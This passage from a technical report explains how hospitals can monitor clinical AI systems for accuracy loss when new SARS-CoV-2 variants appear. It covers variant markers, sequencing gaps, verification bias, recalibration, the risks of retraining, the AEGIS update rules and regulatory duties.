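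PHE's *Investigation of novel SARS-CoV-2 variant*, a briefing from January 2021, checked the marker in 23,428 samples that laboratories had also sequenced. The S target failed in 99.6% of viruses with the deletion and 0.05% of those without it. But other lineages had the deletion too. In the week of 12 October 2020, only 3% of the sequenced viruses with the deletion were Alpha. The share had risen to 64% three weeks later and to 100% by the last week of December.

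Mixing up the variants makes a monitor underestimate the loss of sensitivity. With markers, as with calendar periods, the measured difference in sensitivity is (1 − a − b) times the true one. In the week of 2 November, 36% of viruses with the deletion were not Alpha, so b was about 0.36, and a was probably close to zero. A hospital that treated every S-gene failure as Alpha would have measured about 64% of the true difference that week, and nearly all of it by mid-December.

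The marker came back into use when Omicron appeared. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2021) pointed it out in the statement that named the variant. Delta, then dominant, lacked the deletion, so a missing S signal separated the two well. In *Using PCR Screening for Omicron Variant*, WHO's African office advised laboratories to sequence samples with a missing S signal first and store the others. About 5% of known Omicron sequences lacked the deletion at that point. WHO (2022) warned in January that the marker would miss BA.2, because all BA.2 sequences lacked the deletion. According to *S-Gene Target Failure as an Effective Tool*, a study from Switzerland and Liechtenstein, the S signal was missing again in BA.4 and BA.5. A sample with all three targets detected therefore suggested Delta in December 2021 but could equally have been BA.2 a few months later.

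The S signal can also disappear without a deletion. In *The spike gene target failure (SGTF) genomic signature is highly accurate*, 13 samples without the signal were neither Alpha nor Omicron, and seven of these had no deletion in the S gene. One possible cause is a low amount of virus, because the S target tends to be the least sensitive of the three. A Dutch study, *Increased risk of infection with SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1 compared with Delta*, therefore used only samples in which the other two targets gave a signal within 30 rounds of copying. A hospital that follows this rule has no variant label for patients with little virus. If its AI system misses those patients more often, measured sensitivity will be too high for every variant, though a comparison of variants at similar amounts of virus is still fair.

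PHE called the link between the deletion and the test a coincidence, and the next variant may not have such a link. If it doesn't, laboratories can use PCR tests for particular mutations. WHO suggested a test for a mutation in Delta. A positive result identified Delta, and a negative result meant that the sample might be Omicron and should be prioritized for sequencing. Such tests are possible only after someone has sequenced the variant and found a mutation that sets it apart.

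### Few viruses are sequenced, and the results come late

Sequencing has declined sharply since the height of the pandemic. The main shared database, run by GISAID, held 16.8 million SARS-CoV-2 sequences at the end of June 2024 (GISAID, 2024) and 17.6 million at the end of January 2026 (GISAID, 2026). It grew by roughly 40,000 sequences a month between those dates, compared with an average of about 310,000 a month from the start of 2020 to mid-2024. In its summer 2026 overview, WHO (2026) describes surveillance and sequencing as "declining and unrepresentative" and warns that this makes new variants harder to detect quickly.

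National figures show how little this leaves for monitoring an AI system:

- In the United States, national surveillance had 2,579 sequences from samples collected between 1 December 2025 and 11 February 2026. Shakya and colleagues found BA.3.2 in five of them.
- In Northern Ireland, laboratories sequenced 21 samples in eight weeks of March and April 2026, according to the Public Health Agency's *COVID-19 genomics bulletin* (2026).
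- In the European Union and its neighbours in the European Economic Area, only two countries had enough data in February 2026 to estimate the share of each variant, according to the ECDC's *Communicable Disease Threats Report* (2026).
- In New Zealand, PHF Science's *COVID-19 Genomics Insights Dashboard (CGID) Report #73* (2026) lists 54 genomes from cases reported in the four weeks before 7 August. A variant that caused 5% of cases would account for about three of them.

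Access to shared data has narrowed too. Nextstrain, which publishes family trees of the virus, last updated its GISAID-based analyses on 1 October 2025, according to its *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (2026). It still updates its analyses based on open databases every week.

The results also come late. *SARS-CoV-2 genomic surveillance using rapid point of care COVID-19 antigen tests* reports a median delay of 22 days from swab to reported variant at California's public test sites in late 2022. In the Czech Republic, the median was 25 days over 2021 and 2022, and only 1.2% of samples had a published sequence within a week, according to *Developing molecular surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 in the Czech Republic (2021–2022)*. For the first BA.3.2 case in each country, Shakya and colleagues found a median delay of 18 days, with a range of 3 to 123. Australia's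 national system for *Listeria*, a foodborne bacterium, also took a median of 26 days from sample to report in 2023, according to *Effects of Decentralized Sequencing on National Listeria monocytogenes Genomic Surveillance, Australia, 2016–2023*. Omicron took over in England within about six weeks, so a 25-day delay would have left a hospital less than half of that time to compare Omicron with Delta.

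Sequencing only a few cases weakens the evidence further. In the regional system example, 50 patients a week had the new variant and the system missed 20 of them. If a laboratory sequences only 10% of these cases, the hospital knows of five patients with the variant, about two of whom the system missed. At the old miss rate of 10%, two or more misses among five patients would occur by chance about 8% of the time. If all 50 cases were sequenced, 20 or more misses would almost never occur by chance at that rate.

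Laboratories also don't choose samples at random. In New Zealand, PHF Science's *COVID-19 Genomics Insights Dashboard (CGID) Report #67* (2026) covers 1,426 cases from seven weeks around the turn of the year. Laboratories had sequenced 79 of the 153 patients admitted to hospital with a positive PCR test (52%), but only about 10% of the other cases. Samples with little virus often produced no usable genome. *Overview of SARS-CoV-2 genomic surveillance in Central America and the Dominican Republic* reports that access to tests and local rules for sorting samples influenced which viruses laboratories in Central America sequenced.

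This selection always affects estimates of how common a variant is. It affects estimates of the system's sensitivity to that variant only if the chance of sequencing is related to the system's errors. If laboratories mostly sequence severe cases and the system mostly misses mild ones, sensitivity measured on sequenced patients will be too high. Sequencing every sample with an S-gene failure makes the variant look more common than it is but need not distort the sensitivity estimate.

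### Markers, stored samples and pooling

A marker test costs little and can cover every positive sample, so the hospital can reserve sequencing for checking the marker. The marker works best when many laboratories read it the same way. In Belgium, eight laboratories used the TaqPath test and sent their results through the same software. *Nationwide quality assurance of high-throughput diagnostic molecular testing during the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* reports that these laboratories could follow new variants much faster than with any other typing method.

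If a hospital stores samples, it can get the variant labels after it has noticed a problem. An Arizona programme, described in *Large-Scale Saliva-Based Clinical Surveillance Enables Real Time SARS-CoV-2 Outbreak Detection*, froze positive samples at −80 °C until it could sequence them. During the Omicron surge, it sequenced each day's newest samples first and worked through the rest in the following months. Of the 69,595 samples it tried to sequence over the whole programme, 78% gave a usable result.

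The hospital can choose the most informative samples from its freezer to sequence. In the regional example, the system missed 115 of 1,000 infected patients. The hospital could sequence samples from all 115 misses and a random 115 of the 885 infections that the system detected. It would find the new variant in 20 of the misses (17%) and about four of the 115 detected infections it sequenced (3%). The odds of having the new variant are about six times as high among the misses, which matches the true odds ratio for a miss, (0.4 ÷ 0.6) ÷ (0.1 ÷ 0.9) = 6. At the California laboratory's cost of about $120 per sample, the hospital would spend about $27,600 on these 230 samples, instead of $120,000 on all 1,000.

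Pooling results across hospitals helps when each has only a few sequenced cases. If three hospitals each have five patients with the new variant and two misses, together they have six misses among 15 patients. At the old miss rate, six or more misses among 15 would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time, while two or more among five at a single hospital would occur about 8% of the time. The hospitals need to run the same software version at the same threshold, and each should compare its new-variant patients with its own other patients before the results are pooled.

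Hospitals can use wastewater testing to decide when to start saving samples. By 11 February 2026, Shakya and colleagues had found BA.3.2 in 132 wastewater samples from 25 US states and in samples from five patients in four states. In most states, the wastewater signal came many weeks earlier. A wastewater result can't label an individual patient, but it shows that some patients in the area probably have the variant.

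### When testing depends on the system's output

All these methods start from confirmed infections, so verification bias affects them whenever doctors use the system's output to decide whom to test.

Suppose 200 patients have an infection and the system flags 120 of them, so its true sensitivity is 60%. Doctors test 90% of flagged patients but only 20% of unflagged ones.

| | Infected patients | Infections confirmed | Confirmed ÷ chance of a test |
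|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 108 | 108 ÷ 0.9 = 120 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 16 | 16 ÷ 0.2 = 80 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 87% | 60% |

The hospital knows of 124 infections, and the system flagged 108 of them, so the apparent sensitivity is 87%. The last column corrects this figure using inverse probability weighting. Each confirmed infection in an unflagged patient counts as five, because only one in five unflagged patients was tested.

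Verification bias also lowers apparent specificity. If the same hospital had 1,800 uninfected patients and the system flagged 180 of them, true specificity would be 90%. Doctors would test 162 of the flagged patients and 324 of the unflagged ones, so apparent specificity would be 67%. The same weights correct this figure.

Apparent sensitivity also changes when doctors test more unflagged patients. If reports of an outbreak lead them to test half of these patients instead of a fifth, they will confirm 40 of the 80 missed infections, and apparent sensitivity will fall from 87% to 73%.

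The weights are right only if, within each row of the table, infected patients are as likely to be tested as everyone else. Doctors usually choose to test patients who look ill. If they still test 20% of unflagged patients but find 32 of the 80 infections this way, the weighted total becomes 160 and the estimated sensitivity falls to 43%, which is too low. A hospital can reduce this error by calculating separate weights for patients with different symptoms.

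Weighting can't correct for a group that nobody tests, and a novel presentation is likely to produce such a group. Suppose that 50 of the 80 missed patients have a cough and the other 30 have only a sore throat, which doctors don't yet associate with the disease. Doctors test 32% of the patients with a cough and find 16 infections, which the weights correctly scale up to 50. They test none of the patients with only a sore throat, so the estimate leaves out those 30 infections and puts sensitivity at 120 of 170, or 71%. The hospital therefore has to test some unflagged patients at random, whatever their symptoms. If it tested a random 10% of those with only a sore throat, it would expect to find three infections, each weighted to count as ten.

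Random testing takes many tests because most unflagged patients are healthy. In the larger example, the system leaves 1,700 patients unflagged, including 80 with an infection. Testing a random 20% of the unflagged patients takes 340 tests, which find 16 infections on average but often as few as 10 or as many as 22. The estimated sensitivity would typically fall between 51% and 72%. This estimate is precise enough to rule out the apparent 87%, but not to measure a small change from one month to the next.

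When a hospital needs both infection and variant labels, it must multiply the chances of getting each. If an unflagged patient has a 20% chance of being tested and a confirmed infection has a 10% chance of being sequenced, each missed patient with a known variant represents 50 such patients. One more or one fewer can greatly change the result, which is another reason to use markers or stored samples.

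### Outcomes that come late or change

Risk scores have a different problem, because their labels depend on what later happens to the patient. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* (Poddar, Marwaha and colleagues, 2024) describes a score that predicts whether people with ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the colon, will have surgery within six months. Nobody can fully check such a prediction until the six months have passed.

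Early results can mislead in either direction. Suppose 100 patients have entered hospital a week into an outbreak. Five have died, 15 have gone home and 80 are still there. Deaths make up 25% of completed stays and 5% of all patients, but neither figure measures the risk of dying within two weeks. The safest method is to count only patients admitted at least two weeks ago, but the monitor then lags two weeks behind the outbreak.

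A hospital can estimate two-week deaths sooner by using the usual timing of deaths. If 40% of two-week deaths normally occur in the first five days, and eight of the first 100 patients with a new variant die in that time, the projected total is 20. The projection fails if the variant changes the timing. For example, if the variant kills faster and 80% of two-week deaths come in the first five days, the total will be ten. An intermediate outcome, such as needing oxygen within two days, is also available sooner, but the hospital has to check that it still predicts death as it did before.

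Diagnosis codes also lag. US hospitals had no separate code for COVID-19 until April 2020, and the code introduced then does not record the variant. If a monitor takes its labels from codes, a new disease first appears as a rise in older diagnoses, then seems to begin on the day the new code comes into use. Laboratory results are a better source once a test exists. Until then, hospitals can keep patients' notes, images and samples and relabel the cases later. Relabeling comes too late to protect those patients, but it shows how the system handled the first cases.

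Treatment can also change the outcome. Suppose an alert system flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop organ failure without early treatment, and misses another 10 who develop it. Its true sensitivity is 40 of 50, or 80%. If doctors treat every flagged patient and prevent half of the expected cases, only 20 flagged patients develop organ failure, so sensitivity calculated from the records is 20 of 30, or 67%. The alerts for the 20 patients whose organ failure was prevented look like false alarms. Retraining the system on these records would teach it that such patients are at low risk.

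A new variant can then make the system appear to improve because the treatment works less well against it. If the treatment prevents only a quarter of the organ failure cases the variant would otherwise cause, 30 flagged patients develop organ failure and apparent sensitivity rises to 30 of 40, or 75%, even though the system detects as many patients as before.

An alert can also cause the outcome it predicts. Doctors wanted to use the colitis score described by Poddar and colleagues to help decide which patients would benefit from planned removal of the colon. If a high score persuades a doctor to recommend the operation, the resulting surgery makes the prediction look correct, even if the patient would not otherwise have needed it.

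Some quantities can still be measured despite these effects. Treatment after an alert doesn't change whether a swab taken beforehand contained the virus, so sensitivity for infection is unaffected. For sepsis, a blood culture taken before antibiotics is a better label than later organ failure, which treatment can prevent. A hospital can also check whether predicted risks match outcomes under current care, as long as it doesn't interpret them as risks without treatment. To learn what would happen without alerts, it can run a new system without showing doctors the results before putting it into use, as the Amsterdam researchers did with their blood-culture tool. Once doctors rely on the alerts, withholding them from a random group would give the clearest answer, but this is hard to justify if the alerts save lives.

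### Choosing patients and using expert panels

A hospital that can label only some cases can choose those where errors seem most likely, such as patients on whom several models disagree or who belong to an unusual cluster. Dolin and colleagues propose using the subgroups a monitor identifies to decide where to collect labels, though they treat the scarcity of labels as an open problem at every stage of monitoring.

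Suppose the system is wrong about 30 of 100 patients in a suspicious cluster and 36 of the 900 others, and the hospital can afford 100 labels. It splits them evenly:

| | Patients | Labelled at random | Errors found | Patients each label stands for | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious cluster | 100 | 50 | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 50 | 2 | 18 | 36 |

The raw error rate among labelled patients is 17%, but weighting gives the correct rate of 6.6% for the whole hospital. The cluster's error rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 45%. If the hospital had chosen all 100 patients at random, only about ten would have come from the cluster, and three errors among them would have given an interval of 7% to 65%. Sampling the cluster more heavily makes the overall rate less certain, because each additional error among the other patients raises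 it by 1.8 percentage points.

Besides the suspicious cases, the hospital should label a random sample of the rest, because only that sample can reveal errors that all the models share, such as missing pneumonia when the X-ray looks clear.

Laboratory tests cannot supply every label. Doctors have to judge whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, and a new disease may have no test at all for its first weeks. Hospitals then use a panel of experts. If three doctors are each right 85% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. When a disease presents in a new way, their errors are unlikely to be independent, because they learned from the same earlier cases. If all three misread the same images, the majority is no more accurate than one doctor. The two radiologists who sorted the Wuhan scans, for example, both relied on criteria from the first wave.

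Panel members should first judge each case independently and without seeing the system's output, since they might otherwise adopt its errors. They can also use evidence the system did not have, such as later scans, laboratory results and the course of the illness. An "uncertain" category is useful in an outbreak because it marks cases to review once doctors know more about the disease. Forcing experts to answer yes or no would hide how much the reported sensitivity depends on their guesses.

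### Machine labels corrected by a human sample

Software such as a language model can read thousands of medical reports and extract a label from each, but some of those labels will be wrong. Prediction-powered inference combines them with a small sample checked by people. To estimate how often a clinical AI system is wrong, the method calculates

corrected error rate = (average of m over all patients) + (average of h − m over the checked patients).

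Here m is 1 if the system was wrong about a patient according to the machine label and 0 if not, and h is the same but uses the human label. The first average uses every patient. The second measures how far off the machine labels are, and is reliable only if the checked patients are a random sample or are suitably weighted.

Suppose a language model labels 10,000 reports and, judged by those labels, the system was wrong about 8% of patients. Experts check a random 400 of the reports. The machine labels imply 32 errors in this sample. The experts reject two of these and find 14 that the labels missed, for a total of 44. The correction is (44 − 32) ÷ 400, or three percentage points, so the corrected error rate is 11%.

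The experts' labels alone would also give 11%, but with a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points. Adding the machine labels reduces the margin to about 2.0 points, as if the experts had checked about 930 patients instead of 400. Using the machine labels without the correction would give 8%, which is wrong despite its margin of only about 0.5 points. The gain depends on how often the two kinds of label agree. If the machine labels were little better than guesses, adding them in this simple way could widen the margin.

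This method is most likely to be misunderstood when a variant is new. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 patients have the variant, and neither the clinical AI system nor the language model recognises its presentation. When the system misses one of these patients, the machine label matches the system's output, so the miss looks like a correct answer. A random check of 400 patients will include only about two people with the variant. The corrected rate for the whole hospital is still valid, but the estimated error rate for the variant depends almost entirely on those two people.

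Experts who check the labels can miss the same cases. If a radiologist's report describes the lungs as clear and the experts read only that report, they will repeat the mistake and the correction will be zero. They need evidence beyond the report, such as a PCR result or a second look at the image. A language model trained before the outbreak may also attribute the symptoms to an older disease, even when the report describes them well.

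The hospital can reduce the problem by checking more patients from suspicious clusters and weighting them, as in the table above. It also has to keep checking new patients, because a correction measured in October applies to October's mix of diseases. If the language model misreads a variant that arrives in December, adding October's three-point correction to the error rate calculated from December's machine labels will give a result that is too low.

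## What should follow an alarm, and who is responsible for acting?

After an alarm, someone has to decide whether patients are at risk, how to protect them in the meantime and whether to change the system. A hospital can take some of these steps within hours, but others require labelled cases that take weeks to collect, and usually help from the company that made the system.

| Step | Evidence it needs | Harm if it is wrong |
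|---|---|---|
| Rule out a data fault | Logs of software versions, machines, units and missing fields | Staff dismiss a real variant as a technical problem |
| Review recent errors | Labels for recent patients, including some the system did not flag | A few striking cases point to the wrong cause |
| Warn users | A plausible risk to patients | Too many warnings teach staff to ignore them |
| Restrict use | A group that staff can recognise, and a better alternative for it | Patients lose help the system still gave them |
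| Change the threshold | Signs that the system still ranks patients correctly | More false alarms or missed cases among everyone else |
| Recalibrate | Outcomes for a representative sample of recent patients | Risks become right on average but stay wrong for some groups |
| Retrain | Many labelled cases of the new variant, and separate cases for testing | The new version gets worse on older variants |
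| Switch off | A comparison with care without the system | Doctors miss cases the system would have caught |

The hospital does not have to follow the table in order. Rotalinti and colleagues base the urgency on how fast and how large the change is, what probably caused it and how much harm it could do. They measure size partly by the number of patients whose care would change, which can be more informative than a fall in AUC. After a sudden, large change in a diagnostic or triage system, they would consider suspending the system at once and notifying the authorities. For a slow, small change in a screening system, closer monitoring and a planned recalibration may be enough.

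### Checks that come first

To check quickly for a software fault, the hospital can run a stored set of old cases through the system again. If the outputs differ from those in the log, the software or its settings have changed. If they match, the hospital can look for changes in the data that reach the system, such as new units or a field that is no longer filled in. In the readmission study by Singh and colleagues, correcting a difference in how two hospitals had extracted one input recovered part of the lost accuracy. A fault and a new variant can also occur at the same time, so the hospital should check whether the errors persist after it repairs the fault.

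A hospital also needs less evidence for a step it can easily undo. In the made-up hospital with the X-ray reader, the system missed three of five patients with the new variant. That is enough evidence to warn doctors that an unflagged X-ray does not rule out pneumonia, because a warning takes little effort and the hospital can withdraw it, but it is far too little to justify retraining the system. The warning should also tell doctors what to do, such as ordering a PCR test for patients with certain symptoms even if the system has not flagged them.

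### Restricting use or switching off

Switching off the system can do more harm than the fault, even if it feels safer. The regional system, for example, screens 1,000 infected patients a week and detects 90% of infections with older variants and 60% with the new one. In this example, doctors working without it would recognise 70% of infections, whatever the variant.

| Infections found per week | System on | Off for everyone | Off for the new variant only |
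|---|---|---|---|
| Older variants (950) | 855 | 665 | 855 |
| New variant (50) | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| All (1,000) | 885 | 700 | 890 |

Switching the system off would find five more infections with the new variant and miss 190 others. It becomes the better choice only when the new variant causes more than two thirds of infections. A hospital in a fast-moving wave may therefore have to revisit the decision every week.

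The last column has the best results of the three, but staff can't tell which variant a patient has during the visit, so they would have to restrict use by symptoms instead. In the group with a sore throat and no cough, the system found 78 of 100 infections, more than the 70 that doctors would find alone, because it easily detected most of the group's infections with older variants. Switching it off for this group would mean missing eight more infections a week. It would be better to keep the system running but stop relying on it to rule out infection. If 900 uninfected patients with the same symptoms also go unflagged, testing every unflagged patient in the group would take 922 tests and find the 22 missed infections, or about one for every 42 tests.

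False alarms also take up staff time, which is why Michigan suspended its sepsis alerts in April 2020. The calculation above does not include this staff time.

Software can enforce some restrictions. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes a layer between AI tools and the clinic that could, for example, block a CT screening tool when the scanner settings are outside the range it was validated for. Repeated overrides by doctors, or signs of bias against a subgroup, could also trigger a restriction or suspension. Such rules work well for scanner settings, which come with the image. The variant is rarely in the record when the system analyzes the scan, so a rule for variants would have to use symptoms, place or date instead.

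Changing the threshold is the right remedy when all the scores have shifted but patients are still ranked in the same order. In the invented sepsis example, every prediction rose by a step and alerts went from 130 to 395. Raising the threshold from 20% to 50% would restore the original 130 alerts, for the same patients. Lowering the threshold doesn't help an image reader when a variant leaves the lungs looking clear, because uninfected patients with clear lungs get the same scores and the system would flag them too.

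### A survival model that corrected itself

A hospital can also automate the repair. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (2022), Levy, Coppa and colleagues tested this on COVID-19 patients at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York. Their main model uses a few routine measurements, such as age and blood tests, to estimate whether a patient will survive for 28 days after admission. They trained it on 7,346 patients from the first weeks of the pandemic, then replayed the records of 25,677 later patients, up to April 2022, in order of arrival.

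The monitor looked at the latest 2,000 patients and moved forward 500 patients at a time. It measured the integrated calibration index, which is the average gap between the predicted risks and the risks observed among patients with similar predictions. If the gap exceeded 0.03, or three percentage points, the model updated itself. The method the researchers chose, logistic recalibration, keeps the model's inputs and their relative weights and fits only two numbers, a and b:

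new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

With a = −0.9 and b = 1, for example, a predicted 40% risk of death becomes 21%, and a predicted 10% becomes 4%.

| Updating method | AUC | Average calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed model) | 0.758 | 0.119 |
| New a only | 0.753 | 0.021 |
| New a and b | 0.755 | 0.016 |
| New weights for the same inputs | 0.749 | 0.014 |
| New choice of inputs and new weights | 0.758 | 0.019 |

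The fixed model's predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average, although it ranked patients about as well as the updated models did. Most of the error probably came from a change in the overall death rate. Deaths within 28 days also fell by 12 points, from 23% among the early patients to 11% among the later ones, and changing a single number in the model can correct most of such an error. At many decision thresholds, using the fixed model was worse than the better of two crude policies, which were to treat every patient as high-risk or to treat no patient as high-risk. The updated models generally had a positive net benefit.

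The result is good evidence for recalibrating when a death rate changes, but weaker evidence that the method works across variants. Levy and colleagues report similar accuracy across three variants, but they assigned the variant by date. Their "Alpha" period starts in March 2020, months before Alpha was known, so it mixes Alpha with the original strain. They also chose the window and the limit using data up to November 2021, which covers most of the test period, and only the Omicron wave came entirely afterwards.

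The monitor would also be slow to react to a new variant. Suppose the predictions are right for older variants and 10 points too high for a new one. After 500 patients with the new variant, the average gap in the window is 2.5 points, which is below the limit. After 1,000, the gap is five points and the update begins, but half of the window is still older cases, so the correction removes only about half of the error. Each of these steps comes at least 28 days late, because patients' outcomes must be known first. Levy and colleagues included this delay in their test and found that leaving it out made the results look too good.

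### The case against automatic retraining

When treatment after an alert prevents deaths, a replacement model trained on the resulting records can produce many more false alarms. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 intensive-care patients. Without extra treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the other 900 would die, so the model catches 80% of deaths with a specificity of 94%. Doctors treat the flagged patients and save 20 of the 40 who would have died.

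The hospital then trains a new model on these records, which contain 30 deaths, 20 of them among the flagged patients. To catch 80% of deaths again, the new model has to flag four of the ten patients who died among the other 900. If nothing in the data distinguishes those ten from the rest, it has to flag about 360 of the 900, and specificity drops to 55%. It also estimates the risk for patients like the original 100 at 20% instead of 40%, so doctors who start treatment only above 30% would stop treating the patients who benefited most.

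A simulation published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023 measured how large such effects could be, using data from 130,000 critical-care admissions. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, it covered three situations:

- A hospital used a model that predicts death and then retrained it once. The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity.
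- A hospital used a model for acute kidney injury and then built a new model to predict death. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.
- A hospital introduced both models at the same time. Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

If these are shares of the original value, a specificity of 80% would fall to between 73% and 49% in the first case. The second case is the hardest to guard against, because the team building the new model may not know that another model has influenced their data. But the figures come from a simulation, which has to assume how often doctors follow a prediction and how much their treatment helps. A model that doctors mostly ignore would do little damage to the data used to build the next one.

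The Northwell results seem to contradict the simulation, since updating there helped a great deal. This may be because recalibration with two numbers can't reverse how the model ranks patients by risk, whereas retraining can. The Northwell study also doesn't rule the problem out. Triage and palliative-care teams used the survival model extensively, so its predictions may have influenced some of the deaths and survivals used to update it.

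The researchers who ran the simulation don't rule out updating models. According to ACP Internist, they want developers to simulate planned updates at each site before using a model there, and to record when and how predictions influence decisions. That record can show which outcomes the model may have changed. The researchers also warn that hospital records may be unsuitable for training at all. An accompanying editorial argues that monitoring models and responding to drift should remain a priority even when newer tools compete for funding.

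*Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) puts more weight on the danger of not updating a model. It proposes that each hospital repeatedly validate and fine-tune its AI systems on local data. The systems would adapt faster than under ordinary post-market surveillance, though possibly at a higher cost. This would help with a variant that reaches one region first. But if the model has already influenced local outcomes, validating on them repeats the error. The hospital would need labels that treatment can't change, or data from patients whose doctors did not see the prediction.

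A trial design in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* could supply patients whose care the algorithm has not influenced. In its example, a sepsis algorithm appears to harm one group of patients. The hospital returns that group to standard care and keeps using the algorithm for the others. The developers then retrain the algorithm on data collected during the pause before putting it back into use. Those data are free of the algorithm's own influence, which answers the main objection to retraining, although the description of the design does not emphasise this. For a rare variant, collecting enough data might require a pause longer than the wave.

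### AEGIS: rules for releasing an update

*AEGIS*, by Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, sets out fixed rules for updates to medical AI. The researchers, most of them at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, published the system in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. It checks separately whether a new version is fit for release and whether the version in use is still safe.

For the first question, AEGIS tests each new version on a "golden" set of patients that never changes and never enters the training data. These are the rules for a sepsis model, in the order in which AEGIS applies them:

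| Finding | Decision on the new version |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity is below 65% | Reject |
| Sensitivity is below 66%, specificity is below 60%, or sensitivity is more than 1.5 points below that of the first approved version | Clinical review |
| Between 30% and 70% of the inputs have shifted, or there are concerns about fairness or explainability | Conditional approval, with closer monitoring |
| None of these | Approve |

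For the second question, AEGIS tests the version in use on the newest patients. It raises an alarm if performance is below a safety limit, if it is clearly worse than on the golden set, or if more than 90% of the inputs have shifted. A hospital can therefore get an approval for the new version and an alarm for the old one together, which means it should switch to the new version. The worst combination is a rejection with an alarm, because the version in use is at risk and has no replacement.

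The researchers ran 11 rounds on intensive-care records, with 4,067 patients in the golden set. AEGIS approved the first six versions, all built on data from one hospital. The researchers designed the other five rounds to trigger particular decisions. For instance, patients from a second hospital led to a conditional approval, and 25,000 corrupted records led to a rejection with an alarm after sensitivity fell to 43%. This confirms that the rules work as written, but gives little evidence of how well they would catch an unplanned change.

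In one of these rounds, after a batch of 100 patients with extremely distorted values, AEGIS raised an alarm about the old version and approved the new one. The new version's sensitivity was 2.6 points below that of the first approved version, more than the 1.5 points allowed. The full system deferred that check, while a simpler system without the alarm would have sent the new version to clinical review. Skipping that review is risky during an outbreak, because the new version may have learned from the same unusual data that set off the alarm.

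A more realistic test compared patients from the two hospitals without any artificial changes. The share of shifted inputs passed the 30% limit in only 11% of the second hospital's batches of 200 patients, but in all of its batches of 500, with no false alarms. Even with 1,000 patients, an average of only 54% of inputs had shifted, so a complete change of hospital would not have reached the 90% needed for an alarm. Under the rules in the March 2026 preprint, a shift in 80% of inputs would not on its own trigger a conditional approval or an alarm. A variant that changes a few symptoms would shift far fewer inputs than that.

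Afdideh and colleagues state that their drift score does not measure concept shift. The alarm can still react to the effects of concept shift through the performance check, but only if experts have labelled the newest patients' data. The limits used in the tests are illustrative, and no hospital has yet used AEGIS on live patients in a published test.

The second experiment, on software that outlines brain tumours in MRI scans, points to a problem with the golden set. The Dice score measures how well the software's outline overlaps with the correct one, from 0 to 1. The best approved version scored 0.742 on the golden set and 0.892 on its newest patients. Four rounds later, a new version scored 0.707 on the golden set and 0.931 on the newest patients, and AEGIS rejected it. The newest patients differed between rounds, so 0.931 doesn't prove an improvement. But a golden set from before an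 outbreak has no cases of the new variant, so the same rule could block a version that detects the variant much better and older cases slightly worse. A second fixed set of confirmed cases of the variant would let reviewers weigh the gain against the loss.

### What regulators require

Most medical AI systems on the market are locked, meaning they don't learn from new patients and the maker needs regulatory assessment to change them. In the United States, the main way to speed this up is a predetermined change control plan. As Afdideh and colleagues explain, the maker describes in advance which changes it may make and how it will test them. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the plan, changes within its limits need no further submission. The FDA's guidance on these plans dates from August 2025 and is not legally binding. Rotalinti and colleagues add that a plan covers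 how to reverse an update that worsens performance.

Such a plan could cover recalibration to a new death rate, because the maker can specify the method before knowing the rate. A plan for retraining on an unseen variant is harder to write, but the maker could still commit to a minimum number of confirmed cases and a minimum sensitivity for any new variant.

The FDA's database of adverse events is poorly suited to detecting a gradual loss of accuracy. Harm to a patient can prompt a report, but a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% does not count as an adverse event. Afdideh and colleagues cite an analysis of 943 reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023, little more than one report per device. By June 2026, the FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 AI devices. Dolin and colleagues cite a figure of 9% for tools with a surveillance plan, but this covers only plans on record and does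 not show how many hospitals monitor a system on their own.

In the European Union, the Medical Devices Regulation requires makers to monitor their products after sale. According to Afdideh and colleagues, no EU law yet has an equivalent of the American plan. The EU AI Act, which also applies, lets makers of high-risk systems avoid a new assessment for certain changes by documenting them in advance. Rotalinti and colleagues expect most medical AI to count as high-risk, which creates duties for the organisations that use it as well as for its makers. These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, monitoring duties come mainly from the Medical Devices Regulation.

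In the United Kingdom, manufacturers must provide evidence that a device performs as intended throughout its life. Rotalinti and colleagues, whose group the UK regulator convened, note that regulators rarely monitor devices continuously themselves. Regulators instead enforce manufacturers' duties through surveillance requirements and audits. UK data protection law can also apply, because a system that becomes inaccurate for some patients may be using their data unfairly.

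Neither of these two papers describes a duty to monitor performance by pathogen variant. The rules require makers to monitor performance but largely let them choose the measures, limits and patient groups. Regulators can act on a single variant, as the FDA did when it listed PCR tests that it expected to miss Omicron. But although a laboratory can check a PCR test against a new variant's genome, nobody can predict from the genome how infection with that variant will appear on an X-ray.

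### Who knows what, and who can act

Three organisations each hold part of the evidence. The hospital sees the patients, has the system's outputs and eventually learns the outcomes. The maker knows what data the system was trained on, can change the system and may hear from many hospitals, but it often never learns which patients had the disease. The public-health laboratory knows which samples contained the new variant, but not what the system's outputs were for those patients. None of them alone can calculate the system's miss rate for the variant.

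To combine the evidence, the laboratory can return the variant result with the sample number so that the hospital can match it to the system's log. The hospital can then send the maker a table showing, for each variant, how many infected patients the system flagged and how many it missed. The table should also give the software version, the threshold, and the share of flagged and unflagged patients who had a reference test, so that the maker can correct for verification bias. The maker can add up these tables from many hospitals without receiving patients' records.

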